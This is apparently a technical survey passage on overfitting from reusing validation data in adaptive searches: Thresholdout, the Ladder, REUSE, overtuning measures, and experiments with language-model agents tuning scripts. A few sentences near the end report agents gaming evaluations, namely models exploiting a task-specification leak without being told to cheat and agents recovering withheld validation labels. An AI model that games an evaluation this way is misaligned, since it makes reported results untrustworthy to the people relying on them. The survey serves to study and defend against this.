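The best-of-N formulas assume that nobody designs a candidate in response to earlier scores. The same assumption supports a guarantee that covers all candidates at once. For one candidate scored between 0 and 1 on n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true quality by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). For N candidates, the chance that any score misses by that much is at most N times as large. If this total may not exceed δ, every score lies within

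margin = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of the truth. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.8 points for 50 candidates and 4.2 points for a million. It grows only like √(log N / n), so a long list costs little.

An agent that writes its fiftieth script has already seen 49 scores on the same validation examples. If an earlier script gained from a quirk of those examples, the agent will tend to keep the code responsible, and the new script's validation score will be biased in its favour. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the new script, because it requires a candidate chosen independently of the examples. The bound still holds if N counts every script that the agent might have written under any series of scores, but that number can be extremely large. Researchers in adaptive data analysis study this problem and look for ways to keep the number small.

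### Overfitting through scores alone

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard that requires no modelling. The attacker submits k random lists of yes/no labels, keeps those that score above 50 percent against the n hidden labels, and takes a majority vote among them on each example. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. Even if the hidden labels are coin flips, the vote scores above 50 percent by an amount of order √(k/n). With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, a normal approximation puts its score at about 61 percent, compared with about 52.6 percent for the best single list.

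Counting the possible votes explains the size of the effect. The attacker uses one bit from each of the k scores, so 2^k votes are possible. Putting N = 2^k into the margin formula gives a margin of order √(k/n), which matches the attack. In the worst case, adaptive reuse replaces log k with k in the margin.

An analyst can make the same kind of error without trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training and 10,000 validation examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 strongest in a simple vote. This classifier scored over 63 percent on both sets, although no classifier can beat 50 percent on fresh data. They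 point out that cross-validation would not have helped, for the same reason as in the earlier example of leakage through feature selection.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the searcher and the validation set (which they call the holdout). The searcher may study the training data freely but can reach the validation data only through the algorithm, which handles each candidate as follows:

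1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training data and on the validation data.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The searcher learns only that the candidate has not overfitted.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the validation average plus noise and deducts one from a budget B.
4. Once the budget is spent, it stops answering.

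The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means replacing any one validation example hardly changes the probability of any series of answers. The searcher therefore cannot fit a candidate to particular examples. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than n².

The constants in the proof are large. By its formula, when the budget for overfitted candidates is small, answering 50 queries to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence takes about 5 million validation examples for each candidate in that budget. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 points and less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting on random labels, and its answers were off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the attributes carried a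 weak real signal, the same analyst found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

A search over flexible models would quickly use up the budget, because such models often score close to 100 percent on their training data and much lower elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues note that the training average is only a first estimate and that the theorem allows any other. A cross-validation score computed within the training data would use up the budget more slowly.

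### The Ladder

A search must determine whether a new candidate beats the incumbent, but the exact score of a failed candidate matters little, so it needs less information than Thresholdout provides. Blum and Hardt built the Ladder on this observation. The organiser fixes a step size, such as one point. If a new candidate beats the best released score by more than the step, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previously released score.

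Scores run from 0 to 100 percent, so a one-point step allows only about 100 improvements, however many candidates the searcher submits. A list of when the improvements came and how large they were describes everything the searcher has learned. Because this list is short, a suitable step keeps the error of the best released score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n examples. No method can do better than √(log k / n), and Blum and Hardt left the gap between the two rates open. In theory, the Ladder has a large advantage only in long searches. Leaving out constants and the log n term, its rate for 5,000 examples and 50 submissions is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the worst case with full scores. At 5,000 submissions, the two figures are 0.12 and 1.

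Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen queries. This limit does not apply to the Ladder because it reports only the best score, not a score for every candidate.

A version without a preset step releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two candidates. For the earlier pair, which disagree on 10 percent of 1,000 examples, this is 1.0 point, so an improvement of half a point would go unreported. Blum and Hardt call this test heuristic because adaptively chosen candidates violate its assumptions. Under the voting attack with 4,000 labels, it allowed only a small bias.

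They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few near-ties in the top ten changing places. The Ladder therefore did not visibly worsen a leaderboard that had little overfitting to begin with. The replay cannot show how the teams would have worked with less feedback, because they had designed their submissions while seeing Kaggle's full scores.

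### Short descriptions

Studies of Kaggle competitions and of new ImageNet test sets have found much less overfitting than the worst case permits. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test one explanation, that successful machine-learning strategies have short descriptions. A description might specify a type of network, an optimiser, a learning rate and a few other familiar choices, and so short a description cannot contain much information about 5,000 particular examples.

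The theorem behind this idea reuses the margin formula. If a finite set of M descriptions and a procedure that turns each one into a candidate without using the validation data are both fixed before anyone looks at those data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation scores of all M candidates lie within √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)) of their true quality. The search can use the validation data in any way to pick a description, because the bound covers all M candidates.

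Bertran and colleagues apply the theorem to a stricter version of the Ladder. For each candidate, the agent receives one bit showing whether it beat the incumbent. The experimenter sets limits of 50 queries and seven improvements in advance. The first candidate always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement the agent has learned only where the other j − 1 fell among the remaining 49 queries. There is one possibility for the first improvement, 49 for the second and about 14 million for the seventh. With 5,000 examples and 95 percent confidence for the whole run, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 3.1, 3.6, 3.9, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.7 at the next six.

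The same counting gives margins for other kinds of feedback. The next table lists them for 50 candidates and 5,000 examples, again with 95 percent confidence.

| Feedback to the agent | Possibilities to count | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| None, candidates fixed in advance | 50 | 2.8 points |
| One bit, at most seven improvements | 14 million for the seventh | 4.7 points |
| One bit, any number of improvements | about 10^15 | 6.1 points |
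| Exact score | about 10^181 | 20.5 points |

These margins are worst-case guarantees and do not predict the error of an ordinary search. A sharper inequality gives narrower intervals for accuracies far from 50 percent. At 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the interval after seven improvements runs from 2.5 points below the score to 2.0 points above it.

### Experiments with explorers and reproducers

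Bertran and colleagues ran their experiments with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets covering census incomes, synthetic gene-expression data, film-review sentiment (SST-2), CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, text prediction, and a reward model for human preferences. In the main experiment, an "explorer" agent improved a training script for up to several hundred rounds and saw the full validation score each time. Whenever a version set a new best score, the researchers saved it as a checkpoint. A second agent then compressed the strategy behind each checkpoint into at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh "reproducer" agent received this description and the training data, but had no access to the explorer's code or the validation data.

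With 32 tokens, the reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. With 64 tokens, the reproducers again matched at 38 checkpoints. In a separate test on text prediction, performance held steady down to 16 tokens and collapsed at eight, when the description lost the batch size and other settings. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a hidden test set throughout.

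A reproducer "matched" if the explorer's score was no more than 5 percent better in relative terms. This is a loose standard, since an accuracy of 89.6 percent would match one of 94 percent. Reproducers with an empty description reached 91.1 percent on SST-2 and 79.2 percent on census incomes, which would have matched the explorers that received one-bit feedback and finished at 94.3 and 81.9 percent. The count of 38 is strong evidence that the explorers had not overfitted grossly, but they could still have overfitted by a few points, which matters when a search chooses between similar scripts.

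The theorem does not settle the question either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token messages that the margin for 5,000 examples is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

The result for one-bit feedback is more useful in practice. On the hidden test for all eight datasets, explorers that learned only whether each script beat the best so far matched or slightly outperformed explorers that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues ran each condition three times. On the five classification datasets, the validation–test gap (the difference between a candidate's validation score and its hidden test score) was 0.0 to 1.9 points, inside the guaranteed intervals. They infer that agents mostly choose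 between strategies whose effects are large enough to show up in a single bit. A search that fine-tunes a nearly finished model might lose more from one-bit feedback.

### A stress test with readable validation data

If compression fails when a search has overfitted, that failure can also be used to detect overfitting. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise the validation score by any means and let them read the validation examples and their labels. For some datasets, the researchers also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The explorers then trained on the validation data.

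At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the hidden test score. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer, by the 5 percent standard, at all 38. They also failed at six of the other 64 checkpoints, so six of the 44 failures (14 percent) were false alarms.

The alarm worked on flagrant cases. The advantage an agent gains by training on validation examples disappears when a reproducer has to work without them, and reproducers were instructed to ignore any advice to use such data. The test did not include an agent that sees only scores and slowly adapts to them over hundreds of rounds. It also counted any checkpoint with a gap of up to 10 percent as honest, so it provides no evidence about overfitting of two or three points.

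### REUSE

The bound of Bertran and colleagues limits the error of each score. A search that modifies its incumbent step by step may instead need assurance that each replacement was a real improvement. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide this with a method called REUSE in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* With REUSE, the probability is at least 95 percent that every replacement in a run has higher true quality than the incumbent it displaced. They call a replacement a promotion, and a replacement that brings no true improvement a false promotion.

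REUSE makes each decision with a paired sign test. It runs the new candidate and the incumbent on the same evaluation examples and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. If the candidate is no better, it wins each remaining example with probability at most one half. Suppose the two differ on 40 examples and the candidate wins 28. A fair coin gives 28 or more heads in 40 tosses 0.8 percent of the time, so this result would pass a single test at the 5 percent level.

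A search runs many tests, and its candidates depend on earlier results. REUSE therefore tells the search only which candidate it promoted, if any, and spreads the 5 percent over all the histories of decisions that could have occurred. With K candidates per round, there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories before round t that contain p promotions, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds. Each comparison in round t receives the error allowance

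allowance = 0.05 × w × v / (C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1))

with w = 1/(t(t+1)) and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). The extra factor K covers the choice among the current candidates, and w and v keep the total below 5 percent however long the search runs. Half of each allowance goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. In the first round with eight candidates, the sign test must reach 0.08 percent, so 28 wins out of 40 would fail.

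The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows as the search proceeds. If a candidate and the incumbent differ on 10 percent of 10,000 examples, that improvement is about 1.2 points in the first round and about 3.1 points in round 100 after five promotions.

Sun and colleagues use another attack to prove that some such increase is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules. The attacker adds a useless feature to each small real improvement, and sets the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the feature happens to fit the evaluation examples. Each promotion therefore identifies a feature that fits by chance. The attacker then combines all these features in a final candidate with no true improvement, which passes unless the threshold has risen enough.

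Sun and colleagues claim that earlier work that restricts feedback, including that of Bertran and colleagues, does not account for the information in the decisions. The claim is wrong about the one-bit rule, because that rule's bound counts every possible series of answers. REUSE adds a test of each step.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the task of distinguishing one type of forest from all others in Covertype, a public dataset. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, such as a different tree depth or set of features. The evaluation set had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers repeated every search with 30 random seeds and measured true improvement on 50,000 other examples withheld from the searches.

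The table below compares five ways of deciding which candidates to promote. "Highest score" promotes the candidate with the largest positive gain on the evaluation set. "Elite" does the same but develops its proposals from one of the four best configurations so far. "5 percent test" applies an ordinary significance test to each candidate, and "Divided 5 percent" splits the 5 percent equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons. Improvements are in percentage points over the starting classifier.

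| Rule | True improvement, 2,000 examples | False promotions | True improvement, 10,000 examples | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 7.04 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 | 71 of 426 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 89 of 429 | 6.85 | 59 of 410 |
| 5 percent test | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| Divided 5 percent | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

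REUSE made no false promotions, while the share under other rules reached 20.7 percent, for Elite with 2,000 examples. Its average true improvement was within 0.04 points of the best rule at both sizes. At the smaller size, however, four of the 30 REUSE runs raised that average by ending 9.7 to 10.8 points above the start, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. The median run gained less with REUSE (6.93 points) than with the highest-score rule (7.18), and without those four seeds the averages are 6.5 and 7.0. The four runs may reflect a real advantage of searching differently, but they are too few to tell.

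The highest-score rule made 75 false promotions and still finished as high as REUSE on average. Most of the false steps were small, with a largest loss of 0.89 points, and later real improvements outweighed them. In this search, the safeguard mainly made claims about progress trustworthy and had little effect on the final classifier. For the 2,000-example runs, REUSE could certify an average total improvement of at least 3.1 points from the evaluation set alone, while the true average was 7.0.

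The rules also differ in more than the promotion test. Only REUSE first develops a draft on 20,000 separate development examples, and it consults the evaluation set only when the draft clearly beats the incumbent on those examples. In a follow-up with 2,000 evaluation examples, REUSE consulted that set about four times per run, whereas the other rules scored up to eight candidates on it in every round. Because REUSE consults the set rarely and tests one candidate at a time, the number of possible histories stays small, which explains how it could promote more often than the rule with the divided 5 percent. A stricter variant that tested the best candidate on the evaluation set in every round also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it averaged one promotion per run, compared with 3.2 for standard REUSE.

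To see what the final test contributes, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening by cutting the development set to 500 examples and accepting any apparent gain. Over ten runs with 10,000 evaluation examples, the final test rejected all nine candidates that brought no true improvement and allowed 47 promotions, none false. Without the final test, the search made six false promotions, though final quality was again similar.

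### When the guarantees fail

All these guarantees require independent validation examples from the population in which people will use the finished candidate. If 5,000 recordings come from 250 people with 20 recordings each, and the correlation within a person is 0.6, the earlier approximation gives an effective sample of about 400, and the margin grows from 4.7 points to about 16.5. Restricting feedback also cannot reveal whether future data will differ from the validation data. Neither experiment tests this case, because Bertran and colleagues and Sun and colleagues drew their validation and hidden test examples at random from the same pools.

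The guarantees also depend on counting everything the search learns about the validation data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant controls several accounts, the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several agents that query separate Ladders on the same data and share their results create the same problem. The researcher can avoid it by sending all the agents' candidates through one Ladder and counting every query.

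More detailed scores also carry more information. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers benchmarks that score each submission on several criteria and track the best result under every weighting. For such benchmarks, the number of test examples needed for safe adaptive reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Responding only to clear improvements is therefore a weaker defence when a search sees separate accuracies for each class or task. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a leak through the task specification itself. Frontier language models exploited this leak in the programs they wrote, without being told to cheat.

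This condition fails for agents such as AIDE, because their scripts can read the validation labels and print anything about them. Limiting the reported score to one bit would guarantee nothing unless the experimenter also put the validation labels and scoring code where the agent can't access them. Bertran and colleagues did this in their main experiments, but agents in some case reports have recovered withheld labels, which suggests that the separation needs checking.

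A language model may also have been exposed to the validation data before the search began, which can matter even if it does not remember individual examples. Researchers have tuned methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, and a model trained on their publications has learned which settings scored well there. Both the validation and hidden test halves came from these datasets' standard evaluation images, so a small gap between the halves would not rule out such knowledge. Bertran and colleagues argue against a large effect because their agents needed many rounds to improve and their reproducers failed when given very short descriptions. They concede that this does not settle the question and recommend using data collected after the model was trained.

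Their synthetic gene-expression data come closest to that. The model could not have learned from any publication which settings suited this dataset, yet the reproducers matched the explorer at all four checkpoints, and one-bit feedback worked as well as full scores. Covertype offers less protection because it has been public since 1998, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether Qwen's prior knowledge of it affected their results.

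## Reanalyses of logged hyperparameter searches

Each of the agent experiments above required new searches, but researchers have already published the logs of thousands of hyperparameter searches. For every candidate, some logs contain both the validation score that guided the search and a test score that the search never used. Anyone can use these logs to check whether the test score of the incumbent, the candidate with the best validation score so far, peaked before the search ended.

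Most of these searches took their candidates at random or from a fixed grid, so those candidates did not depend on earlier scores. An analyst can therefore reorder the candidates, stop the run early or apply a different selection rule without training new models, and the result is still a run that could have happened.

### The first clear demonstration

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each from a known distribution, so they could compute the true error. On each dataset they trained a kernel ridge regression classifier and adjusted its hyperparameters step by step to lower its squared error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout, while the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.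 On some datasets the rise was much larger.

Their evidence from real data was weaker. They compared two versions of the classifier on 13 public datasets. The simple version scales all features by the same amount, and the flexible version tunes a separate scale for each feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so the best flexible model is at least as good as the best simple model. Yet the flexible version had the higher average test error on ten datasets, even though it had the better leave-one-out score on eight of those ten. On the heart-disease data, it lowered the squared leave-one-out error from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the test error rate from 16.7 to 22.8 percent.

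These comparisons cover only the final models, so they can't be used to tell whether a search tried a better candidate earlier. Overfitting may not explain all the failures. On the twonorm dataset, the flexible version also had a worse leave-one-out score, 35.6 against 32.5. A thorough search would have avoided that, because the flexible version could have used the simple version's settings.

### Measures of overtuning

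*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines measures that cover the whole run. All use errors, so lower is better.

- *Overtuning* is the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far.
- *Relative overtuning* divides this by the largest gain so far, which is the first candidate's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent. A value of 1 means that the search has lost its whole gain, and a higher value means that it has ended up worse than it started.
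- *Meta-overfitting* is the incumbent's test error minus its validation error, or the validation–test gap.
- *Test regret* is the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any candidate in the run. Oracle selection would reduce it to zero.

The following invented run shows how they differ. Errors are in percent, and the last four columns describe the incumbent after each step.

| Candidate | Validation error | Test error | Incumbent | Gap | Overtuning | Relative overtuning | Test regret |
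|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 36 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | 31 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 33 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 19 | 35 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 0.29 | 4 |

After four candidates the gap is 13 points, but there is no overtuning, because every new incumbent also had a lower test error than the last. The fifth candidate lowers the validation error by one point but raises the test error by two, which reverses two of the seven points gained. Candidate 3 has the lowest test error but never became the incumbent, so it affects only the test regret.

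A search can have low overtuning and still perform poorly. Schneider and colleagues compare a search that tries one candidate, with a test error of 0.35, with one that tries ten and finishes at 0.22, although an earlier incumbent had reached 0.20. The second search is clearly better, even though it is the only one that overtuned.

### Seven collections of logs

Schneider and colleagues applied these measures to seven published collections, which cover linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. Each run had between about 29 and 62,208 candidates. About 60 percent of runs showed no overtuning, 70 percent had relative overtuning below 0.1, and 90 percent were below 1. In the remaining 10 percent, the search ended with a candidate that did worse on the test data than the first one it tried.

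These percentages exclude 38.5 percent of all runs. In the excluded runs, no incumbent improved on the first candidate's test performance by at least 0.001 (0.1 points of accuracy), so computing relative overtuning would have meant dividing by zero or a tiny number. The next table includes these runs.

| Outcome | Share of runs analysed | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| No overtuning | 60% | 37% |
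| Relative overtuning up to 0.1 | 10% | 6% |
| Between 0.1 and 1 | 20% | 12% |
| Above 1, worse than the start | 10% | 6% |
| Left out, almost no test improvement | – | 38.5% |

Some of the excluded searches may have started with a good candidate and kept it, while others may have replaced the first candidate with worse ones. The share of all runs that ended worse than they started is therefore at least 6 percent and could in principle be as high as 45 percent. The first candidate was also easy to beat in many runs, because Schneider and colleagues removed the default settings from two of the collections, which made the first candidate a random draw.

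Noise in the test scores makes overtuning look more common than it is. The measure subtracts the lowest of several noisy test errors, and the lowest tends to underestimate the true error, which is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose two equally good incumbents disagree on 5 percent of 5,000 test examples. The difference in their test accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and the later one will look worse about half the time. If tuning gains a few tenths of a point in total, noise alone can push relative overtuning above 1.

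Overtuning rates also differ greatly between collections. In TabRepo and in the data from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), more than half of the runs overtuned, and more than 15 percent ended worse than they started. FCNet, a collection of small neural networks for regression, had the longest runs and almost no overtuning, so testing many candidates is not enough to cause overtuning. FCNet hardly affects the pooled percentages because it contributes only 16 runs, compared with 14,400 from Nagler and colleagues.

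### Which factors matter

Those 14,400 runs come from an experiment in which Nagler and colleagues ran random searches over 500 candidates on ten binary classification datasets. They tested every combination of data amount, metric, validation method and learning algorithm, and kept 5,000 further examples per dataset for testing. Schneider and colleagues fitted two mixed models to the results, which are regressions that give each dataset and random seed its own baseline. One predicts whether a search has overtuned at all, and the other predicts by how much if it has. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers.

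| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning, if any |
|---|---|---|
| From 500 examples to 1,000 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| From 500 examples to 5,000 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| From one holdout to the average of five | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| From one holdout to 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| From one holdout to 5-fold, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| From accuracy to AUC | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
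| From accuracy to log loss | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| From a linear model to a small neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| From a linear model to XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| From a linear model to CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |

XGBoost and CatBoost build ensembles of decision trees. Log loss scores predicted probabilities and penalises confident mistakes. Searches that optimised accuracy overtuned least often but lost more when they did. One likely reason for the lower frequency is that accuracy on a small validation set moves in coarse steps, so the best configuration so far changes less often.

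The odds of overtuning rise with the number of candidates and then level off. In the fitted curve, they are about as high after 250 candidates as after 500.

For someone who will use the winner, test regret is more informative. Compared with a single holdout, five-fold cross-validation lowered the final regret by 0.006 (0.6 percentage points if the metric is accuracy), and repeating it five times lowered the regret by 0.007, so the 20 extra training runs per candidate helped little. Ten times as much data lowered the regret by 0.010. Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They also left out interactions between factors, so the analysis does not show whether cross-validation helps most when data are scarce.

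They compared random search with two programs for Bayesian optimisation, HEBO and SMAC3, with 250 candidates scored by AUC. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. Both programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the amount of overtuning was about a quarter smaller. Nagler and colleagues found that both also generally achieved better test scores, so using earlier scores to choose new candidates helped overall in these searches.

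### Reshuffled splits

Researchers usually score all candidates on the same split. In a 2018 thesis on tuning support vector machines for 118 datasets, Lévesque drew a new split for each candidate. According to Nagler and colleagues, this gave slightly lower test errors on average, whether candidates were scored by holdout or cross-validation.

The result is surprising, because an error that all candidates share cancels when they are compared on the same split. Nagler and colleagues explain it by the errors that only similar candidates share. A fixed validation set may give a region of mediocre settings better scores than every setting near the optimum. If each candidate has its own split, the errors of the good candidates are less correlated, so one of them will probably score well. With a 20 percent holdout, reshuffling leaves the variance of each score unchanged but cuts the correlation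 between two candidates' errors to a fifth. It has almost no effect on k-fold cross-validation, which already uses every example for validation once.

In simulations, reshuffling helped when many settings were nearly as good as the best and their errors were only weakly correlated, but it hurt when the errors were strongly correlated. In experiments scored by AUC, a reshuffled holdout often matched five-fold cross-validation with a fifth of the training runs. With log loss and little data, reshuffling usually made the result worse.

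Schneider and colleagues confirm that reshuffling helps only in certain settings. Over all random-search runs, it slightly increased overtuning and had no detectable effect on test regret. In the runs that used holdout validation and AUC, it lowered the odds of overtuning by 23 percent and test regret by 0.006, but widened the validation–test gap by 0.055. The searches chose better candidates even though their winning scores were more inflated, so the gap would have been a misleading way to judge reshuffling.

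### Early stopping

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, propose ending a search when further progress on the validation score would be smaller than the score's own error. If no candidate's validation error is off by more than ε, and the incumbent's validation error is within r of the lowest possible, then

incumbent's true error − best possible true error ≤ 2ε + r

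Once r is smaller than ε, reducing r further can improve this bound only a little. Neither quantity is known, so the method estimates both. It uses the model inside Bayesian optimisation to calculate an upper limit for r. For ε, it uses the standard deviation of the incumbent's cross-validation score, which it calculates by multiplying the variance between the k folds by 1/k + 1/(k − 1) and taking the square root. In the earlier five-fold example, where the variance was 0.0005, this gives 0.015. The search would stop when, according to the model, an improvement of more than 1.5 points was no longer plausible.

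Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 tabular datasets with ten-fold cross-validation and up to 200 candidates. On average, it saved 14 percent of the time for XGBoost and raised the test error by a relative 0.3 percent. For random forests, it saved 32 percent of the time and raised the error by 0.4 percent. Stopping after ten candidates without progress saved 84 percent of the time but raised the error by 5 percent for XGBoost and 3 percent for random forests. Stopping early lowered the test error in some runs, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. But none of the rules they compared lowered the average test error, so the later candidates helped on the whole.

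Schneider and colleagues added the rule to HEBO and ran it on the data of Nagler and colleagues. The rule cut the odds of overtuning by 42 percent, but the final test score was worse almost as often as it was better. Some searches stopped before they found their best candidates. Schneider and colleagues also note that cross-validation has no unbiased variance estimate. The evidence therefore supports early stopping mainly as a way to save time.

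### A separate set for the final choice

A searcher can also reserve some labelled data for choosing among the best candidates at the end. This removes the advantage of candidates that happened to suit the first validation set, but it leaves less data for training and search. Schneider and colleagues report that the loss outweighed the benefit in Lévesque's study, and the chosen models did worse on the test data. The trade-off may differ for language-model agents, and the next section compares separate search and selection splits for them.

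Lévesque had more success with a method that needs no extra data. It chooses the candidate that the Bayesian optimisation model predicts will score best, rather than the one with the best raw score. The prediction draws on the scores of similar candidates, so one lucky result counts for less, much as with the shrinkage described earlier.

### Whether more iterations widen the gap

Two studies of automated machine learning, in which a program chooses the learning algorithm as well as its settings, differ on whether the gap between validation and test scores grows with longer searches. In 2019 Fabris and Freitas examined auto-sklearn on 17 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues, they often found a gap on datasets of 1,000 or fewer examples, but no significant correlation between its size and the number of iterations. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm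 Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared random search with SMAC3 on 64 datasets and found that the gap grew with the number of iterations of Bayesian optimisation.

*Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* separates selection bias (*selection-based* overfitting) from the effect of adaptive reuse (*adaptive* overfitting). Schröder (2024), in a master's thesis with the same title, shows how to measure the two. One measure is the average gap of the incumbents at a given iteration, over many repetitions of the search. The other is the average gap of all candidates proposed at that iteration, whether or not they became incumbents. Random search ignores earlier scores, so its proposals should not become more overrated as the search goes on. Schröder found adaptive overfitting by Bayesian optimisation on 41 of 48 classification tasks, but not on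 most of the 16 regression tasks.

Schröder's later study gives stronger evidence on this question. It repeated each search 100 times, whereas Fabris and Freitas ran auto-sklearn once per dataset. If each run counts as one data point, 17 runs can establish only correlations above about 0.48. Auto-sklearn also combines several models into an ensemble, which may have hidden an effect of the search itself.

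A growing gap still does not imply overtuning. Schneider and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation had the larger gap in this comparison but slightly better test scores. Schröder also tried to reduce the gap with Thresholdout, the noisy-feedback algorithm from the previous section. The optimiser received only Thresholdout's outputs, but Schröder used the true validation scores for the final choice. This reduced overfitting by 12 percent but lowered the selected candidates' test performance by 0.3 percent, averaged over the classification tasks.

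### Searches that write new code

All these studies fix the search space in advance. Each candidate is a combination of known options, and the researchers' code splits the data and computes the score. A candidate therefore can't leak held-out rows, choose an easier split or print a false score, all of which are possible when an agent writes the script. This means the errors in the logged scores are mostly sampling noise, and they can't be used to estimate how often a search over agent-written scripts would select a broken one.

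Replaying a log also works less well for such agents, because each script depends on the scores of earlier ones. An analyst can use an agent's log to compare rules for choosing among the recorded scripts, but comparing rules for guiding the search requires new runs.

The size of the real differences between candidates may also change. An agent that introduces a new type of model or new features may achieve gains much larger than the noise, which would make overtuning rarer. But it also has more ways to fit the quirks of a validation set, which would make overtuning more common. Logs of fixed search spaces cannot show which effect is larger.

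Even logs of ordinary tuning may miss part of the search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that analysts often manually try several ways of preparing the data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. A log that begins with the prepared data omits these trials. An agent's log can be more complete because data preparation is part of each script it records.

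## Experiments with language-model agents that search by proxy and by test score

To measure how much an agent loses by searching on a proxy, an experimenter has to run it again using the hidden test scores to guide the search. Toledo and colleagues did this on their 22 Kaggle tasks and measured the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that won at least a bronze medal.

### Searching on the hidden test score

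The experiments compared four agents, all running the language model DeepSeek R1 and using five-fold cross-validation as the fitness function. One was AIDE. The other three had new prompts for drafting, debugging and improving scripts, and differed in how they picked the next script to work on. The greedy agent, like AIDE, always improved the best script so far. The tree-search agent also spent time on little-explored branches that looked weaker. The evolutionary agent kept a fixed number of scripts, favoured the fitter ones as parents, and replaced the least fit with the parents' offspring.

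The experiment had three conditions:

- The validation score guides the search and picks the final script, which is the normal procedure.
- The validation score guides the search, but the experimenters submit the script with the best hidden test score.
- The hidden test score guides the search and picks the final script.

With the validation score alone, AIDE won medals in about 40 percent of attempts, the greedy agent in 45.5 percent and the tree-search agent in 47 percent. Using the test score throughout raised the medal rate by 9.4 percentage points for the tree-search agent, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, 15 for the greedy agent and 16.6 for AIDE.

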